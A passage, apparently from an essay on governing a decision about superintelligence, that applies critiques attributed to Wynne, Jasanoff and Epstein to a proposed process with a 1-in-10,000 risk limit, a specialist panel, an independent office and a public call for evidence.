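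Wynne would object at an earlier step, to the number itself. Setting a limit of 1 in 10,000 treats ignorance as risk, and five of the specialists have already said they cannot supply the figure. The limit could also lead officials to think that only the danger is in dispute. Some people would oppose a private company owning a superintelligence even if it were perfectly safe, and the process will consider their objection only if the terms panel thinks to ask about ownership.

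Jasanoff would ask who appointed the independent office and who could hold it accountable. She would presumably want people to be able to reopen the terms whenever later steps exposed a bad assumption, which the design does not yet allow. Epstein might add that choosing 20 specialists who already qualify would exclude someone like Mark Harrington, although the public call for evidence would at least give such a person a place to start.

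The terms panel's freedom to add questions is only a partial answer to Wynne. Its members can add only what they think of or what somebody has mentioned, and the office decides who briefs them on the first morning.
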